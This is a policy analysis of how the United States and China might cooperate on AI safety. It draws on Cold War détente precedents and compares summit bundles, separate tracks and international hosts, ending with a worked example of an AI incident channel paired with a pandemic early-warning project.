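In November 2022, CSIS and the Brookings Institution began a joint project on how rivals cooperate. Besides the smallpox study, it commissioned studies of Cold War arms control, US–China work on HIV, and the response to Ebola in West Africa. The organizers then tried out the lessons at a four-day unofficial meeting in Italy on agriculture.

CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition* concludes that cooperation works best where each government can see its own interest in it, and that leaders should use summits to force their bureaucracies to act. In its example, Biden and Xi agreed on police cooperation against fentanyl at their 2023 summit and reviewed it a year later. American overdose deaths fell in the meantime, though other causes may have contributed.

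CSIS also reports the objection that asking Beijing for cooperation gives it leverage to demand concessions elsewhere. Some American officials worry that cooperation would make Washington less willing to compete, for instance over Taiwan or export controls. In *Cooperation amidst Great Power Rivalry*, an essay for the same project, Leffler replies that cooperation is an indispensable part of national security policy. All four of the project's studies are about cooperation that succeeded at least in part, so they can't show whether the same ingredients were present in efforts that failed.

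Several proposals from 2026 try to avoid the leverage problem by ruling out bargaining. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own systems safer because it wanted to, and the two would exchange information about threats and testing. He argues that a government that adopted safety measures only to get chips would carry them out half-heartedly. The exchanges would also let each side judge how well the other understood a risk, which is easier than judging whether its promises are sincere.

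*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) turns this into a detailed plan in which technical experts would meet regularly to discuss a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons, while export controls stayed off the agenda. The paper attributes the trouble at Geneva in 2024 partly to the Americans sending technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. It rejects two more ambitious plans. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would constrain both countries' AI, and the analyst Paul Triolo wants agreed red lines and a mechanism for managing crises.

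The kind of cooperation needed depends on whether each country would do enough on its own. If a company skips a safety test because it doesn't know how to run it, sharing the method helps. If it skips the test because a foreign rival might release a model first, each government may need a promise that the other will wait too. The ABM Treaty dealt with the second kind of problem, since neither side would have limited its missile defenses alone. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

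### How AI differs from the technologies of 1972

In 1972 each government owned the missiles it was negotiating about, whereas private companies now develop the leading AI models. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that these companies can change global security faster than governments can write rules.

A government can't report an incident it hasn't heard about. According to Sheehan, Chinese regulators require companies to register and test their models. Ferguson reports that the American executive order of June 2026 only asks some companies to submit powerful models for review before release. Beijing may therefore know more about Chinese companies' systems than Washington knows about American companies' systems, although it may be unwilling to share what it knows.

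Private ownership also caused small difficulties during détente. For example, an American supplier arranged a dam tour for Soviet visitors that Washington had refused them. Governments can still stop companies from sharing. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing the one it had just released to the public, as MacCarthy and Schonander describe. Blocking a transfer is probably easier than making a company disclose an embarrassing accident.

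AI is also harder to count than nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison point out that nuclear weapons are physical objects, while much of the progress in AI happens in people's minds and in laboratories. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons. The Soviet Union violated the 1972 ban on them for years without being caught. Inspectors could perhaps count computer chips and data centers, which are physical. But a limit on chips would not cover better software, much as the Interim Agreement limited launchers but let both sides add warheads.

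Safety research can itself make models more powerful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it safer and also improves its performance. They distinguish four dangers of working with a rival:

- It could push forward dangerous capabilities everywhere.
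- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could reveal secrets.
- It could give someone a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software.

Some researchers think verification and shared protocols are among the safest areas of research for countries to work on together. The seismic stations in Kazakhstan support the case for verification research, since the scientists there were developing a way to check an agreement.

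Supporters of sharing safety technology often cite the electronic locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that earlier contact between experts helped. But a study by Ding, cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), found that sharing more complex safety technology requires closer cooperation and much more trust.

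AI testing looks more like the complex case. To find out whether a model can help design a dangerous virus, testers have to know what makes a virus dangerous. Sheehan suggests sharing techniques that add far more safety than capability, such as one that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but there is no agreed way to measure either percentage. A country that is behind may also gain more from a technique than the country that shares it.

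The speed of AI progress is another problem. The Interim Agreement and most of the technical agreements ran for five years. Ferguson cites an estimate by Anthropic that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. On that estimate, if a five-year agreement restricted only what Mythos could do, others would have the same abilities for at least the last three and a half years. Negotiators would do better to agree on a procedure for changing the rules, for which the yearly naval reviews and the Standing Consultative Commission are useful precedents. Even the vagueness of the 1972 technical agreements might be an advantage in an AI agreement.

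Researchers can cooperate more easily now than before 1972, when many Soviet scientists could hardly work with Americans without official approval. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes scholars from both sides comparing AI rules at Fudan University in March 2026, when the governments were doing very little together. A new agreement would therefore give researchers less new access to each other than the environmental agreement did, and its value would depend more on what officials and companies contributed.

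### Who could act as host

The smallpox campaign depended on the WHO, where neither superpower had to work for the other. The United States and China would find that arrangement hard to repeat. CSIS notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States accused the WHO of being "China-centric" and temporarily stopped funding it. The United States has since left the organization. The WHO can still collect data from China, but it can't offer the two governments equal standing when only one is a member.

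AI has no obvious forum for cooperation between China and the West. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in 2024, did not include China, and the cooperation organization that China launched in 2026 includes no major Western democracy. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* proposes extending the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on ingredients for chemical and biological weapons, to cover AI models. China does not belong to that group either, so the plan would work better for keeping technology from China than for cooperating with it.

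The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* suggests creating a new institution to host the cooperation, modeled on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries founded that institute in 1972 to study shared problems such as energy and the environment. The United States and China would jointly fund the AI version, which would have an international staff. The article argues that espionage never became a major problem at the older institute because it did no secret work. That is reassuring for research that scientists already publish, but governments may be least willing to openly run the tests they care about most.

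### Three ways to organize cooperation

These proposals suggest three broad designs. Governments could announce AI measures and other projects together at a summit, run each subject separately and try to protect it from disputes elsewhere, or give the work to an international body. The détente record contains evidence for and against each design.

| Design | Similar AI proposals | Evidence for | Evidence against |
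|---|---|---|---|
| One summit bundle | CSIS, on using summits to force decisions | The deadline hurried officials into finishing texts in 1972, and official status opened places that had been closed to foreign scientists | American presidents cut technical exchanges after 1979 while keeping existing arms limits |
| Separate, insulated tracks | Sheehan; MacCarthy and Schonander | The naval reviews continued after Afghanistan, and the smallpox work continued after the invasion of Czechoslovakia | The technical agreements were legally separate from the arms limits, but most still shrank |
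| An international host | Kissinger and Allison; The National Interest | The WHO gave both sides a common plan, and the test-ban monitoring network kept running after 2022 | The smallpox campaign ended before the breakdown of 1979, so it never faced that test |

The 1972 package got the technical projects started but gave them little protection later. It was not the kind of bundle people usually object to, which is a trade such as safety measures in return for chips.

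A conditional bundle would probably be more fragile, because each government would know in advance what to withhold. CSIS's *Fifty Years Later, Lessons from Apollo-Soyuz for Today* comes close to proposing one when it suggests offering China joint work on astronaut safety as an added incentive for a trade deal. If the trade deal collapsed, the safety work would be an obvious thing to cancel. The Wolf Amendment, a US law, also restricts how NASA can work with China.

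The naval agreement lasted partly because both navies needed it, and not only because it was kept separate. A separate AI track would need to offer a similar benefit, one that each side would miss immediately if cooperation ended. It would also need political approval to start, as the failed scientific projects of 1970 show.

However, separate tracks can eventually affect security. The American Foreign Service Association's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* traces contacts between the two countries' senior nuclear weapons scientists to mainly civilian exchanges under their 1979 science agreement. The exchanges gave the two governments people who could talk about nuclear weapons, although such contacts do not necessarily change decisions about arms.

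An international host makes it easier for rivals to contribute without appearing to help each other. CSIS gives the example of Gavi, a global vaccine alliance that the United States and China supported while blaming each other for the pandemic. But governments can still cut their funding. In 1982 the Reagan administration ended American government support for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, and the institute kept its American membership only because a private academy took it over.

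### A worked example

Suppose the American and Chinese presidents sign two agreements at the same summit. One sets up the AI incident channel. The other creates a pandemic early-warning project, in which laboratories in both countries test hospital and wastewater samples and exchange the genetic sequences of unfamiliar viruses. Each agreement has a joint committee and a five-year term, and government agencies pay for the work out of their general budgets.

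It is easy to imagine that, a year later, the United States imposes another round of chip sanctions and China wants to respond. According to Fudan University, around the May 2026 summit the White House accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale, and pressure for tighter chip controls continued in Washington.

If officials followed the pattern of 1980–1982, they would first cancel the pandemic project's committee meeting and most of its visits, but keep the agreement itself. Laboratories already exchanging data would probably continue, because health work was among the better-protected programs after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But even the health program shrank then, and new projects would need political approval that might not come. This would especially harm an early-warning system, since the next dangerous virus might appear somewhere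 with no participating laboratory.

The incident channel would be more likely to survive the sanctions if it were already working. Closing it would leave each government with less warning of the other's accidents, so both would have a selfish reason to keep it. Talks about which incidents to report might still stop, and the list would soon be out of date. If the two sides were still negotiating the channel when the sanctions arrived, it could be the first thing they dropped, because it would be as vulnerable as new arms talks were after 1979.

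The channel would probably be more exposed than the naval agreement was, for two reasons. First, the United States was punishing Soviet conduct in 1980–1982, whereas here China would be responding to an American measure. China has cut security talks before, as it did with the nuclear discussions in 2024. Second, chips are part of the AI dispute, and the same trade officials currently handle both issues. However, Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the chip restrictions of November 2026.

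Funding could reduce the damage. A dedicated budget would help with routine costs, but Congress could easily delete it. It would be safer for each country to fund its own laboratories several years in advance and have them exchange data automatically, so that a canceled trip would not stop the warnings. A foundation could cover some of the American costs, as NRDC did in Kazakhstan, but the Chinese laboratories would still need their government's permission.

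Both agreements should renew automatically so that neither lapses through inaction. Individual laboratories should have their own arrangements that would continue if the main agreement ended, like those that allowed American experiments to fly on a Soviet satellite in 1983. The agreement should let technical staff meet without ministers, and both governments should license any necessary equipment when they sign. Otherwise, new export restrictions could hold up a gene sequencer or a secure computer terminal, as they held up the seismic station planned near Moscow.

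The two projects need different hosts. A laboratory network based in a third country could keep sharing virus data even if the two governments stopped meeting. The incident channel has to be fast and confidential, so it should probably remain bilateral. The officials who deal with cyberattacks and AI accidents should run it, as the navies ran theirs, because they would be the first to notice if it stopped working.

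The two governments would also have to decide whether to connect the projects. Tsinghua University recommends that the renewed talks start with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and the second topic overlaps with health cooperation. Singer (2026) notes that some important protections, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to be worldwide. If an alert about an AI-designed virus went to the pandemic laboratories for confirmation, cutting the health project would also weaken the incident channel, so both governments would have more reason to keep the health project. But the laboratories would then be investigating possible weapons. Security agencies would want a say in which samples the laboratories shared, and health officials could no longer easily claim that their work had nothing to do with the rivalry.
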